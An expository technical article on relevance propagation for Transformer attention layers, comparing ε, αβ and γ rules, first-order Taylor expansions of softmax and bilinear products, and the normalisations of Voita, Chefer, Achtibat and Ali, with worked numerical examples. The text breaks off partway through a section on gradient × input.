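# Relevance propagation through Transformer attention layers by first-order Taylor expansion

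## What relevance propagation does and what an attention layer computes

Relevance propagation is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a neural network. These methods divide the output value among the units one layer down, then divide each unit's share among the units below it, and continue until every part of the input has a share. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the best-known version, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They developed it for image classifiers, where it assigns the shares to pixels. Most language models use the Transformer, an architecture built around attention layers, which the original rules do not fully cover. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) extended LRP to translation Transformers in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions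 to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, using a first-order Taylor expansion to approximate the operations that those rules do not cover.

### From text to a logit

A Transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters as an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned during training. Every layer turns these lists into new ones. Each entry in a list counts as one neuron, and its value is the neuron's activation.

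At the top, the model computes one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, write the logit for token $w$ as $x_T \cdot U_w$, the dot product of the final vector at the last position with the output weights for $w$. Relevance propagation usually explains a single logit, but it can also explain the difference between two. To study grammar, for example, Arras and colleagues explain the logit of a verb's predicted form (such as the singular) minus the logit of the opposite form.

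Dividing a function's value among its input features is a different task from measuring its sensitivity to small changes in them. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, illustrate the difference with a linear classifier $f(x) = \sum_p x_p w_p$. A sensitivity score for feature $p$ is $w_p^2$, which can be large even when the feature is absent from the input. The natural way to divide $f$ assigns feature $p$ the amount $x_p w_p$, which is zero in that case.

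### Conservation and messages

Write $R_j$ for the relevance of neuron $j$ in some layer, and $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ for the part of it that passes down to neuron $i$ in the layer below. Researchers call this part a message. Two equations define the scheme:

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

By the left-hand equation, neuron $j$ hands on exactly what it holds. By the right-hand one, the relevance of neuron $i$ is the sum of the messages it receives from above. Together they imply conservation across the whole network:

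$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{\text{input}}.$$

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this conservation of relevance to current in an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into each node equals the current flowing out, so the total is the same at both ends of the circuit. A token's relevance is the sum of the relevance of each neuron in its embedding. Because the total relevance is fixed, Voita and colleagues can rescale it to 1 and read each token's relevance as a proportion of the prediction.

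Conservation alone does not determine the relevance scores. Bach and colleagues show this with a linear classifier whose output is divided among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The shares sum to the output, but every input gets the output's sign, even if its term has the opposite sign. The scores therefore depend on the rule used to compute each message.

### Rules for a linear layer

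Take a neuron that computes $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$, where $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ and $b_j$ is a bias. The ε-rule shares relevance in proportion to signed contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j.$$

The small stabiliser ε keeps the fraction from becoming very large when $z_j$ is close to zero. However, the stabiliser and the bias each absorb some relevance, so the messages don't add up exactly to $R_j$.

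The αβ-rule separates positive contributions from negative ones. With $z_{ij}^+ = \max(z_{ij}, 0)$, $z_{ij}^- = \min(z_{ij}, 0)$, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ for their sums (each including the part of the bias with that sign), Bach and colleagues and Voita and colleagues write

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1.$$

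Many other authors, including Montavon and colleagues and Samek and colleagues, put a minus sign before β and require $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Changing the sign of β converts one formula into the other, and the two are identical at α = 1, β = 0, the setting Voita and colleagues use. At any other setting, copying β from one convention to the other without changing its sign gives a different explanation.

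The γ-rule is a compromise. It keeps negative contributions but enlarges each positive weight by a factor of 1 + γ before sharing:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} (w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)} \, R_j.$$

At γ = 0, the γ-rule is the ε-rule without its stabiliser. As γ approaches infinity, it becomes the z⁺-rule, which is the same as the αβ-rule at α = 1, β = 0, as *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) notes. The simple formula assumes positive inputs, but Transformer activations are often negative. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) describes a generalised version that treats positive and negative values symmetrically.

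A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a neuron has relevance 10, inputs 2, 1 and 3, weights 3, 2 and −1, and no bias. The contributions are 6, 2 and −3, so $z_j = 5$.

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-rule, ε near 0 | 12 | 4 | −6 | 10 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | 10 | 3.33 | −5 | 8.33 |
| γ-rule, γ = 0.5 | 10 | 3.33 | −3.33 | 10 |
| αβ-rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 10 |
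| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 (minus-sign form) | 15 | 5 | −10 | 10 |
| αβ-rule, α = β = ½ (plus-sign form) | 3.75 | 1.25 | 5 | 10 |

The last row is odd because the input that lowered the sum gets the largest positive share. This happens because the two minus signs in $z_{ij}^- / z_j^-$ cancel. Voita and colleagues tried this setting, found that the heatmaps did not look reasonable, and went back to using only positive contributions. Montavon and colleagues also require β ≥ 0, which normally excludes this setting from the minus-sign form.

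The best rule depends on the network and the question. Arras and colleagues report that the ε-rule has worked well on language, while other rules have often worked better on convolutional image networks. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that the positive-only setting discards the distinction between supporting and opposing evidence, which matters whenever an output reflects a balance of the two.

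The ε-rule also needs care with signs. *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (2020) considers contributions of −3, 2, 1 and −1, which sum to −1. Dividing by that sum gives shares of 3, −2, −1 and 1, so the input that lowered the sum most gets the largest positive share. The paper treats this as a distortion and divides by the sum of absolute values instead, which gives −3/7, 2/7, 1/7 and −1/7. These shares have the intuitive signs but no longer add up to 1, so relevance is not conserved. The flipped signs are also often correct. If the layer above multiplies this neuron by a negative weight, a negative value raises the output, and the input that made it negative should get positive relevance.

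### Activation functions and gradient × input

After the weighted sum, many layers apply a non-linear function $g$ to each neuron separately, such as the rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because $g$ has one input and one output, LRP uses the identity rule, which passes the neuron's relevance through $g$ unchanged. Bach and colleagues state more generally that once a neuron's relevance is fixed, the choice of $g$ does not affect how that relevance is split among the inputs.

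A simpler attribution, and a useful yardstick, is gradient × input:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

For a token, this becomes the dot product of its embedding with the gradient of the logit with respect to that embedding. In a ReLU network without biases, the ε-rule with ε = 0 gives the same scores. To see why, suppose a neuron's relevance equals its activation times its gradient $c_j$. An active ReLU neuron has activation $z_j$, so $R_j / z_j = c_j$ and the message to input $i$ is $x_i w_{ij} c_j$. By the chain rule, summing over $j$ gives $x_i$ times the gradient at $x_i$, and the same argument applies one layer down. With a curved activation such as GELU, which is common in Transformers, the scores differ because LRP multiplies by the ratio $g(z_j)/z_j$, while the gradient uses the slope $g'(z_j)$.

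Higgs and colleagues compared gradient × input with relevance propagation on a small ReLU network that forecasts a chaotic three-variable system. Gradient × input correlated at 0.95 with the scores from the ε- and γ-rules, and at 0.68 when the propagation included the αβ-rule with α = 1, β = 0.

Gradient × input scores sum exactly to the output when the function is piecewise linear and scales with its input, so that $f(tx) = t f(x)$ for $t \geq 0$. An attention layer does not scale this way. Ignoring biases and normalisation, doubling every embedding quadruples the attention scores, and the softmax then shifts weight between tokens. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) finds that the gradient in a Transformer reflects the function only locally and so does not reliably identify what each input contributed. The paper names attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons.

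### One attention head

An attention layer moves information between tokens. It usually consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weight matrices. Let $x_t$ be the vector at position $t$. A head first computes three projections at every position, the query, the key and the value:

$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_s = W_K x_s, \qquad v_s = W_V x_s.$$

It then compares the query at position $t$ with the key at each position $s$, which gives the attention scores, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

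$$e_{ts} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(e_{ts})}{\sum_r \exp(e_{tr})}.$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. The weights for one position $t$ are positive and sum to 1. In a model that generates text from left to right, $s$ runs only over positions up to $t$. Finally the head averages the values with these weights and projects the result:

$$o_t = \sum_s a_{ts} v_s, \qquad y_t = W_O \, o_t.$$

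The layer's output at position $t$ is the sum of $y_t$ over all heads.

| Step | Linear? |
|---|---|
| Projections to queries, keys and values | Yes |
| Scaled scores $e_{ts}$ | Only in the queries with the keys fixed, or the reverse |
| Softmax | No |
| Weighted sum $o_t$ | Only in the values with the weights fixed, or the reverse |
| Output projection | Yes |

*HiLRP* (2026) sorts attention operations by algebraic form in much this way, with classes for linear maps, for products of two factors, and for softmax and normalisation. It sorts them by form so that the same rules apply to any attention design built from these operations, without a new derivation.

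The weights $a_{ts}$ alone are not enough to explain a logit. They are the same whichever logit is being explained, and, as *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi et al., 2024) points out, they account only for the softmax output and leave out every other component of the model.

### Where the standard rules stop

Bach and colleagues state the condition under which their rules apply directly. The neuron must have the form

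$$x_j = g\Big( \sum_i h_i(x_i) \Big),$$

with each input entering through a term of its own before anything non-linear happens to the sum. Those separate terms are what the rules share relevance by.

Derivatives can show which steps of attention do not have this form. If $x_j$ has this form and the functions are smooth, the derivative of $x_j$ with respect to $x_1$, divided by its derivative with respect to $x_2$, equals $h_1'(x_1)/h_2'(x_2)$. This ratio can depend only on $x_1$ and $x_2$.

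Counting both weights and values as inputs, one component of the weighted sum is $a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots$. Its derivatives with respect to $a_1$ and $a_2$ are $v_1$ and $v_2$, and their ratio depends on the values, so the component cannot have the required form. The dot product of a query with a key fails in the same way. The practical problem appears even in a single product such as 2 × 3 = 6, where setting either factor to zero removes the whole 6, and the product doesn't determine how much of the 6 to assign to each factor.

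For the softmax, the derivatives of $a_1$ with respect to the scores $e_1$ and $e_2$ have the ratio $-(1 - a_1)/a_2$. With only two tokens, this ratio is always −1, so the softmax fits the form as a function of the difference between the scores. With three or more tokens, the ratio changes with the third score, so the softmax no longer fits. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's vector from each neuron and divides by the standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on every neuron in the vector, so the ratios again depend on all the inputs.

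Papers differ slightly on which operations the standard rules do not cover. Voita and colleagues list softmax, layer normalisation and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output), and treat everything else inside attention as linear. The scores and the weighted sum are linear only while one factor stays fixed. Achtibat and colleagues also list the multiplication of two computed matrices. Binder, Montavon and colleagues had already noted in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) that the standard rules leave out product-type non-linearities. Later methods either hold the attention weights constant or, like AttnLRP, carry relevance through the softmax as well. In 2015, Bach and colleagues had suggested a general way to handle neurons outside the standard form by approximating each neuron with its first-order Taylor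 expansion, which provides the missing sum, with one term for each input.

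## Expanding a neuron to first order

A first-order Taylor expansion replaces a curved function with a constant plus one linear term per input, and the ε- or αβ-rule can then share relevance by those terms. For a smooth function $f$ and a chosen point $\tilde{x}$,

$$f(x) \approx f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x}) \, (x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

The value $f(\tilde{x})$ cannot be attributed to any single input. The approximation also leaves a remainder, which tends to grow with the curvature of $f$ and the distance between $x$ and $\tilde{x}$.

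### From whole classifiers to single neurons

Bach and colleagues first considered expanding an entire classifier at once. They chose $\tilde{x}$ to be a root, where $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, to remove the constant term. In their setting, a positive output means that an object is present and a negative output means that it is absent, so the classifier is most uncertain at a root. They wanted the root close to $x$ to keep the remainder small. They took the derivative at the root and argued against taking it at $x$, because the slope at $x$ has no direct relation to the value $f(x)$ and may lead towards a local optimum instead of a root.

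Good roots are hard to find in a deep network. The nearest root $\tilde{x}$ may look identical to the original image $x$, in which case the difference $x - \tilde{x}$ explains very little. A line from $x$ to an image of another class must cross a root, but the points on that line may not resemble real images. Expanding one neuron at a time is easier because each neuron's function is much simpler.

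Binder and colleagues did this for local renormalisation, a layer in some image networks that shrinks a neuron's activation when its neighbours are active:

$$y_k = \frac{x_k}{\left(1 + b \sum_i x_i^2\right)^c}.$$

Their general recipe takes the derivative at the reference point and splits the constant equally among the inputs. For this layer, a natural reference point keeps $x_k$ and sets every neighbour to zero. At that point, however, the derivative with respect to each neighbour is also zero, so the neighbours would get no relevance even though they suppress the output. Binder and colleagues therefore took the derivative at the actual input, while still measuring contributions from the reference point:

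$$y_k \approx \frac{x_k}{(1 + b x_k^2)^c} - 2bc \sum_{j \neq k} \frac{x_k x_j^2}{\left(1 + b \sum_i x_i^2\right)^{c+1}}.$$

With $b = c = 1$, $x_k = 1$ and one neighbour equal to 1, the true output is 0.33. The first term is 0.5 and the neighbour contributes −0.22, which gives 0.28. If the derivative were taken at the reference point, the neighbour would contribute nothing and the total would be 0.5. Binder and colleagues also say that a neighbour's relevance is proportional to the square of its activation. That holds only if the first term goes entirely to $x_k$, so this case also departs from the equal split.

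Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, went back to roots, but used a separate one for each neuron. Their method, deep Taylor decomposition, expands the neuron's relevance $R_j$ as a function of the activations below, where Binder and colleagues expand the activation $x_j$. For a ReLU neuron whose relevance is proportional to its activation, any point where the weighted sum reaches zero can serve as the root, and the choice of root determines the rule. Take again the neuron with inputs 2, 1 and 3, weights 3, 2 and −1, no bias, and relevance 10:

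| Reference point | Resulting rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | ε-rule, ε near 0 | 12 | 4 | −6 |
| (0.93, 0.29, 3.36), the nearest root | w²-rule, shares by squared weight | 6.43 | 2.86 | 0.71 |
| (0.75, 0.38, 3), reached by shrinking only inputs with positive weights | z⁺-rule | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The weighted sum is linear, so all three expansions are exact. The shares differ only because the reference points differ. Montavon and colleagues choose the reference point based on which inputs are possible. They use the nearest root when inputs can be any real number, and the root that gives the z⁺-rule when inputs cannot be negative, since the nearest root might then contain negative values.

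In a deep network, a neuron's relevance depends on the layers above it as well as the activations below it. The commonly used version therefore assumes that $R_j = c_j x_j$, where $c_j$ is a positive constant, so that the same rules can be applied at every layer.

### The expansion formula

Voita and colleagues follow Binder and colleagues in expanding the activation and taking its derivative at the actual input. The derivation starts from an expansion around the input $x$ and evaluates it at a reference point $\hat{x}$:

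$$f(\hat{x}) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) \, (\hat{x}_i - x_i).$$

Moving the sum to the other side gives an approximation of the neuron's activation:

$$x_j = f(x) \approx f(\hat{x}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) \, (x_i - \hat{x}_i).$$

Each term of the sum goes to its own input, and each of the $n$ inputs also gets an equal part of $f(\hat{x})$:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{1}{n} f(\hat{x}) + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) \, (x_i - \hat{x}_i).$$

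Voita and colleagues set $\hat{x}$ to the zero vector, so that

$$z_{ij} = \frac{f(0)}{n} + x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The second term is gradient × input for this one operation. The $z_{ij}$ now play the part that $x_i w_{ij}$ plays in a linear layer. With α = 1 and β = 0, the αβ-rule turns them into shares:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\max(z_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_{i'} \max(z_{i'j}, 0)} \, R_j.$$

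These shares add up to 1 whenever at least one $z_{ij}$ is positive, even if the sum of the $z_{ij}$ is far from $f(x)$. Conservation therefore holds however poor the approximation is, so checking it cannot reveal the approximation error. Voita and colleagues apply the formula to the softmax inside attention, to layer normalisation and to residual connections.

### Derivative, reference point and constant

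The formula combines three choices, and papers often describe them together as one "point of expansion". A small function separates them. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 10 - x_1^2 + x_1 x_2$$

at the input (2, 0), where $f = 6$. The product term keeps it out of the standard form.

The approximation depends on where the derivative is taken, because the slope changes from point to point. At zero, both slopes are 0, so the linear terms are 0 and the approximation is 10, which is 4 too high. At the actual input, the slopes are −4 and 2, so the linear terms, measured from zero, are −8 and 0. The approximation is then 10 − 8 = 2, which is 4 too low. For any quadratic function, these two errors are equal in size and opposite in sign.

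The reference point can change while the derivative is still evaluated at the actual input. If the reference point is (1, 0) instead of zero, the first linear term is −4, the constant is $f(1, 0) = 9$, and the approximation is 5. The closer reference point gives a smaller error, but the −4 now describes the effect of moving $x_1$ from 1 to 2 rather than from 0 to 2.

The third choice concerns whatever the linear terms leave over, and here definitions differ. For Voita and colleagues the constant is $f(0)$, which is 10 in the example. Achtibat and colleagues define it as everything that the linear terms miss, including the approximation error. When they take the derivative at the actual input, this is

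$$\tilde{b} = f(x) - \sum_i x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

or 6 + 8 = 14 in the example. The remainder of Voita's approximation is

$$r = f(x) - f(0) - \sum_i x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = 6 - 10 + 8 = 4,$$

so $\tilde{b} = f(0) + r$. The two constants differ by exactly the remainder.

The symbols $\hat{x}$ and $\tilde{x}$ are easy to confuse. Voita's $\hat{x}$ is the point from which contributions are measured, while Achtibat's $\tilde{x}$ is the point where the derivative is taken. Achtibat's formula then multiplies that derivative by $x_i$ itself, so contributions are always measured from zero. For the softmax, both methods take the derivative at the actual input and measure contributions from zero, but they treat the constant term differently.

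| Method | Derivative at | Contributions measured from | Constant term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach and colleagues, whole classifier | A nearby root | The same root | Zero, by choice of root |
| Binder and colleagues, renormalisation | Actual input | Input with neighbours at zero | Goes to the neuron being normalised |
| Montavon and colleagues, deep Taylor | A root for each neuron | The same root | Zero, by choice of root |
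| Voita and colleagues | Actual input | Zero | $f(0)$, spread equally |
| Achtibat and colleagues, softmax | Actual input | Zero | $\tilde{b}$, absorbs relevance |

### Three treatments of the constant term

A method can let the constant absorb relevance, spread it over the inputs, or drop it. The same function shows what can go wrong with each. Suppose the neuron has relevance 6, equal to its activation:

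| Treatment | Input 1 (value 2) | Input 2 (value 0) | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tilde{b}$ absorbs relevance | −8 | 0 | 14 |
| Spread $\tilde{b}$ equally | −1 | 7 | – |
| Spread $f(0)$ equally, then share in proportion | −9 | 15 | – |
| Spread $f(0)$ equally, then αβ-rule with α = 1, β = 0 | 0 | 6 | – |
| Drop the constant | 6 | 0 | – |

**Absorbing** keeps the linear terms as they are, but the inputs' relevance no longer adds up to 6. Bach and colleagues already allow a bias to absorb relevance in a linear layer. Achtibat and colleagues treat the constant as an extra neuron with activation 1, so total relevance is still conserved, but the relevance assigned to the constant never reaches a token. The effect depends on the operation, and in layer normalisation the constant would absorb almost all the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend a constant for the softmax because its outputs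 are nonzero when all its inputs are zero. For operations that give zero at zero, such as multiplication, they prefer a rule without one.

**Spreading** restores the sum, but it can assign relevance to an input whose value is zero. Achtibat and colleagues show that this causes a problem one layer down. Suppose input 2 is zero because the layer below added contributions of 3 and −3, and spreading has assigned it relevance 7. With ε = 0.001, the ε-rule produces messages of 21,000 and −21,000. These sum to zero, so the original 7 is lost as well.

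This explosion depends on the rule in the layer below. The αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which Voita and colleagues use, would assign the whole 7 to the positive contribution. Its messages are always fractions of the relevance above, so cancellation cannot inflate them. Achtibat and colleagues nevertheless classify Voita's method as unstable and report numerical problems with it in preliminary experiments.

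Assigning relevance to a zero-valued input can be appropriate. In one of Bach and colleagues' image classifiers, a feature with value zero can still affect the prediction, because the classifier compares it with training examples where the feature is present. They divide that feature's relevance equally among the parts of the image. In the example above, by contrast, the zero-valued input receives relevance only because the constant had to be assigned to some input.

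Dropping the constant divides all the relevance among the inputs in proportion to their linear terms. Here those terms sum to −8 while the output is +6, so each input's relevance has the opposite sign to its linear term. Input 1 lowers the output from 10 to 6 but gets a relevance of +6. If the linear terms nearly cancel, dividing by their sum makes the scores very large.

### The critique of deep Taylor decomposition

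Even when the constant causes no problems, the reference point remains a free choice. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* examines how this choice affects the theory, mainly for ReLU networks, whose input space divides into linear regions. Within a region the gradient is constant, so a first-order expansion is exact. If the reference point lies in a different region from the input, the error has no bound. The paper proves that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the set of valid reference points, which weakens one of the main reasons for expanding neurons separately.

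Suppose first that the reference points stay fixed when the input changes slightly. Within a linear region, differentiating a layer's relevance then gives only the slopes of the layers above. Multiplying these slopes layer by layer is the chain rule, so the result is

$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. With $\tilde{x} = 0$ and no relevance at zero, this is gradient × input. Montavon and colleagues had developed deep Taylor decomposition partly to get something more reliable than the gradient.

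If the reference points move with the input, the formula includes their derivatives. The theory places almost no restriction on how the points move, so a suitable choice can produce any desired scores. The paper concludes that the theory is insufficient because it can justify any explanation.

These proofs concern expansions of the relevance function. Binder and colleagues and Voita and colleagues instead expand the activation and then share the relevance by ratios, so the proofs do not apply directly. A similar reduction to gradient × input holds if we take each operation's derivative at the actual input, measure from zero and let the constant absorb relevance. The chain-rule argument that equates the ε-rule with gradient × input in ReLU networks then applies to any differentiable operation, including those in attention. Arras and colleagues point out that AttnLRP's softmax rule is gradient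 × input for that layer. AttnLRP as a whole differs from gradient × input because of its rules for other operations. Voita and colleagues' method differs because it spreads the constant and keeps only positive terms, and neither method's difference follows from Taylor's theorem.

The critique also includes an experiment on whether reference points share the input's linear region. It used an untrained ReLU network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and no positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs, the researchers calculated the reference points implied by four rules and compared the gradient there with the gradient at the input. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a region, so the test was lenient. Even so, no rule produced matching gradients in the required 100% of cases. For the γ-rule with γ = 1, the gradients matched in 38.70% of cases,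 and in 13.85% the network's output was the same at the reference point as at the input, so the reference point could not explain the output.

One counterexample is enough to show that the rules do not guarantee valid reference points. The percentages apply only to this small, untrained network. According to the paper, larger networks would probably do worse, because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

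The origin is also an unsafe reference point. Montavon and colleagues excluded positive biases so that the output would be zero at the origin. But a ReLU neuron with a bias of −1 is inactive there, with zero slope, so the origin lies in a different linear region from any input that activates the neuron.

Smooth activation functions have no such regions, but repeatedly expanding the relevance function introduces derivatives of up to order $n$ for a network with $n$ layers. Voita and colleagues expand each activation separately, which requires only first derivatives but still leaves a remainder at every curved operation.

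### Judging rules by conservation and by tests

One defence is that a propagation rule needs no derivation from Taylor's theorem if it conserves relevance and performs well in tests. Bach and colleagues define LRP by its constraints and treat the Taylor expansion as one way to satisfy them approximately.

Different sets of relevance scores can satisfy conservation, as Bach and colleagues' linear classifier showed, and this remains true when the scores must be non-negative. Montavon and colleagues give two methods that meet both conditions for an image classifier with positive outputs but explain nothing: dividing the output equally among all pixels, and giving all of it to the first pixel. Bach and colleagues also suggest requiring that an input with a larger positive contribution receive at least as much relevance as one with a smaller contribution. Dividing the output equally still meets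 this requirement, because the requirement allows ties.

Binder and colleagues tested the expansion for renormalisation layers on the CIFAR-10 image set. They replaced pixels with random colours, starting with those with the highest relevance scores, and measured the area under the curve of the falling classification score. A smaller area means that the relevance scores ranked important pixels higher. Using the expansion instead of passing relevance straight through these layers reduced the area from 37.10 to 35.47 with the ε-rule (ε = 0.01), and from 56.13 to 53.82 with the αβ-rule.

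On the larger ImageNet set, the benefit depended heavily on the rule used for the other layers. The expansion reduced the area by 35.84 at ε = 1 but increased it by 8.47 at ε = 100, and it made little difference with the αβ-rule. These results support using the expansion in particular combinations, but do not show that it is better in general. For attention, Achtibat and colleagues use similar replacement tests, while Arras and colleagues compare scores with known grammatical evidence.

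A rule can also pass one test and fail another. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) examined several methods that pass modified relevance backward, including LRP and deep Taylor decomposition. Only DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference activation, produced explanations that depended on the parameters of later layers.

Rules that allow only positive shares are especially prone to giving different neurons similar explanations, because repeated mixing removes the differences between starting points. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other neuron in that layer. After three layers, relevance that began at the first neuron is split 50.4% to 49.6%, and relevance that began at the second is split 49.6% to 50.4%, so the two explanations are almost the same.

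Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) found that the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 highlighted the correct objects in a benchmark of questions about images of simple shapes. *A Rigorous Study* repeated their set-up with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, and compared 1,000 heatmaps. Changing the question moved the highlighted area, but explaining a wrong answer instead of the correct one left the heatmap visually unchanged. The scores identified the right object but did not show why the network preferred one answer to another.

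Tests therefore address the practical part of the critique, because a rule with a weak derivation can still give useful scores for a given model and question. They do not provide the missing theoretical guarantee, and they cover only the failures they were designed to detect. Voita and colleagues use the same positive-only setting, so it is particularly important to check whether their method's scores change when a different logit is explained.

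## The products of weights with values and queries with keys

On its way down from the logit, relevance enters an attention head through the output projection $W_O$, an ordinary linear layer that the ε-rule can handle. It then reaches the averaged values $o_t$. Each component $p$ of that vector is a sum of products,

$$o_{tp} = \sum_s a_{ts} v_{sp},$$

and the model computes both factors of every product from its input. A rule that gives relevance to the weights $a_{ts}$ must carry it on through the softmax to the scores, where it meets a second product, of queries with keys. A rule that gives relevance only to the values needs no softmax rule and never reaches the queries and keys at all.

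### Linear in each factor but not in both

Voita and colleagues use the αβ-rule for both products, although each product is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in one factor only while the other stays fixed. Suppose a head gives two tokens the weights 0.8 and 0.2, and one component of their value vectors is 5 for the first token and 10 for the second. The weighted sum is 4 + 2 = 6. Doubling either the values or the weights gives 12. Doubling both gives 24, whereas a linear function of all four numbers would give 12.

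In a linear layer, the coefficients $w_{ij}$ are the same for every input, so the rule can assign all the relevance to the activations. Attention weights occupy the same place in the formula, but they depend on the input as much as the values do, so there is reason to assign some of the relevance to each.

### Why the ordinary rule doubles relevance

Take one output component with relevance $R(o_{tp})$ and apply the ε-rule (with ε = 0) to each factor in turn. When the values serve as fixed coefficients, the weight $a_{ts}$ receives

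$$\frac{a_{ts} v_{sp}}{o_{tp}} \, R(o_{tp}).$$

When the weights are treated as fixed coefficients, the value $v_{sp}$ receives the same amount. The fractions sum to 1 over $s$, so the weights together receive $R(o_{tp})$, and so do the values. Summing over every position and component gives twice the incoming relevance.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, proved this for ε = 0. Achtibat and colleagues extended the proof to a small positive ε and to the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, whose fractions also sum to 1 on each side. Voita's choice of that setting therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

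The query-key product doubles relevance in the same way. If the softmax rule conserves relevance, a head that receives $R$ passes $R$ to the values, $R$ to the queries and $R$ to the keys, or $3R$ in all.

Arras and colleagues note that both Voita's and Chefer's methods restore the total by normalising the scores afterwards. Normalising only once, at the end, would fix the sum but not the proportions, because relevance that bypasses attention through a residual connection isn't tripled. Suppose a layer sends half its relevance through attention and half around it. After tripling, the attention branch holds 1.5 and the other branch 0.5. Dividing both by 2 restores the total but leaves attention with three quarters of it instead of half. The normalisation has to happen at each product to prevent this.

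### Rescaling the two sides

Chefer and colleagues normalise at the product itself. Write $R^u$ and $R^v$ for the summed relevance that the ordinary rule gives to the two factors, and $R$ for the relevance that came in. They multiply every score on the $u$ side by

$$\frac{|R^u|}{|R^u| + |R^v|} \cdot \frac{R}{R^u},$$

and every score on the $v$ side by the corresponding expression. The first fraction sets how much of the total each side gets, according to the size of its sum. The second brings the side to that amount. The two sides then add up to $R$.

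For a matrix product, the doubling proof shows that $R^u = R^v = R$. The first fraction is therefore ½ and the second is 1, so the procedure divides every score by two. At a residual connection the two sums can differ, so the formula may not reduce to halving.

Achtibat and colleagues object that this normalisation, although it conserves relevance, does not follow from deep Taylor decomposition. Their own rule gives the same numbers at the product, so the objection there concerns only the derivation. The methods differ elsewhere, as Chefer and colleagues build their final map from the relevance of the attention weights alone. They multiply this relevance by the gradient, keep the positive part, average over heads, and then multiply the resulting matrices across layers.

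### Why gradient × input breaks conservation in a head

Ali and colleagues started from gradient × input, which covers every path from a token to the output, including those through the attention weights. They treat the value projection as a separate linear layer, so the head computes $o_t = \sum_s a_{ts} x_s$. They also separate a token's two roles, writing $x'_t$ for the vector that supplies the query at position $t$ and $x_s$ for the vector that supplies the key and value at position $s$.

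For each $t$, the attention weights form a probability distribution over positions. Let $\mathbb{E}_t$ and $\mathrm{Cov}_t$ be the mean and covariance under that distribution. The proposition assumes that scores and tokens are centred, meaning that $\mathbb{E}_t[e_t] = 0$ and $\mathbb{E}_t[x] = 0$ for every $t$. Gradient × input then satisfies

$$\sum_s R(x_s) + \sum_t R(x'_t) = \sum_t R(o_t) + 2 \sum_t \mathrm{Cov}_t(e_t, x) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial o_t}.$$

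Conservation fails whenever the last term is not zero. Ali and colleagues expect this to be common because the scores depend on the tokens.

If every input in a group grows by the same small fraction δ, $f$ changes by approximately δ times the sum of gradient × input over the group.

- If the query token $x'_t$ grows by δ, every score at position $t$ grows by δ too. The softmax then changes each weight by $\delta \, a_{ts}(e_{ts} - \mathbb{E}_t[e_t])$, and the weighted sum $o_t$ changes by $\delta \, \mathrm{Cov}_t(e_t, x)$.
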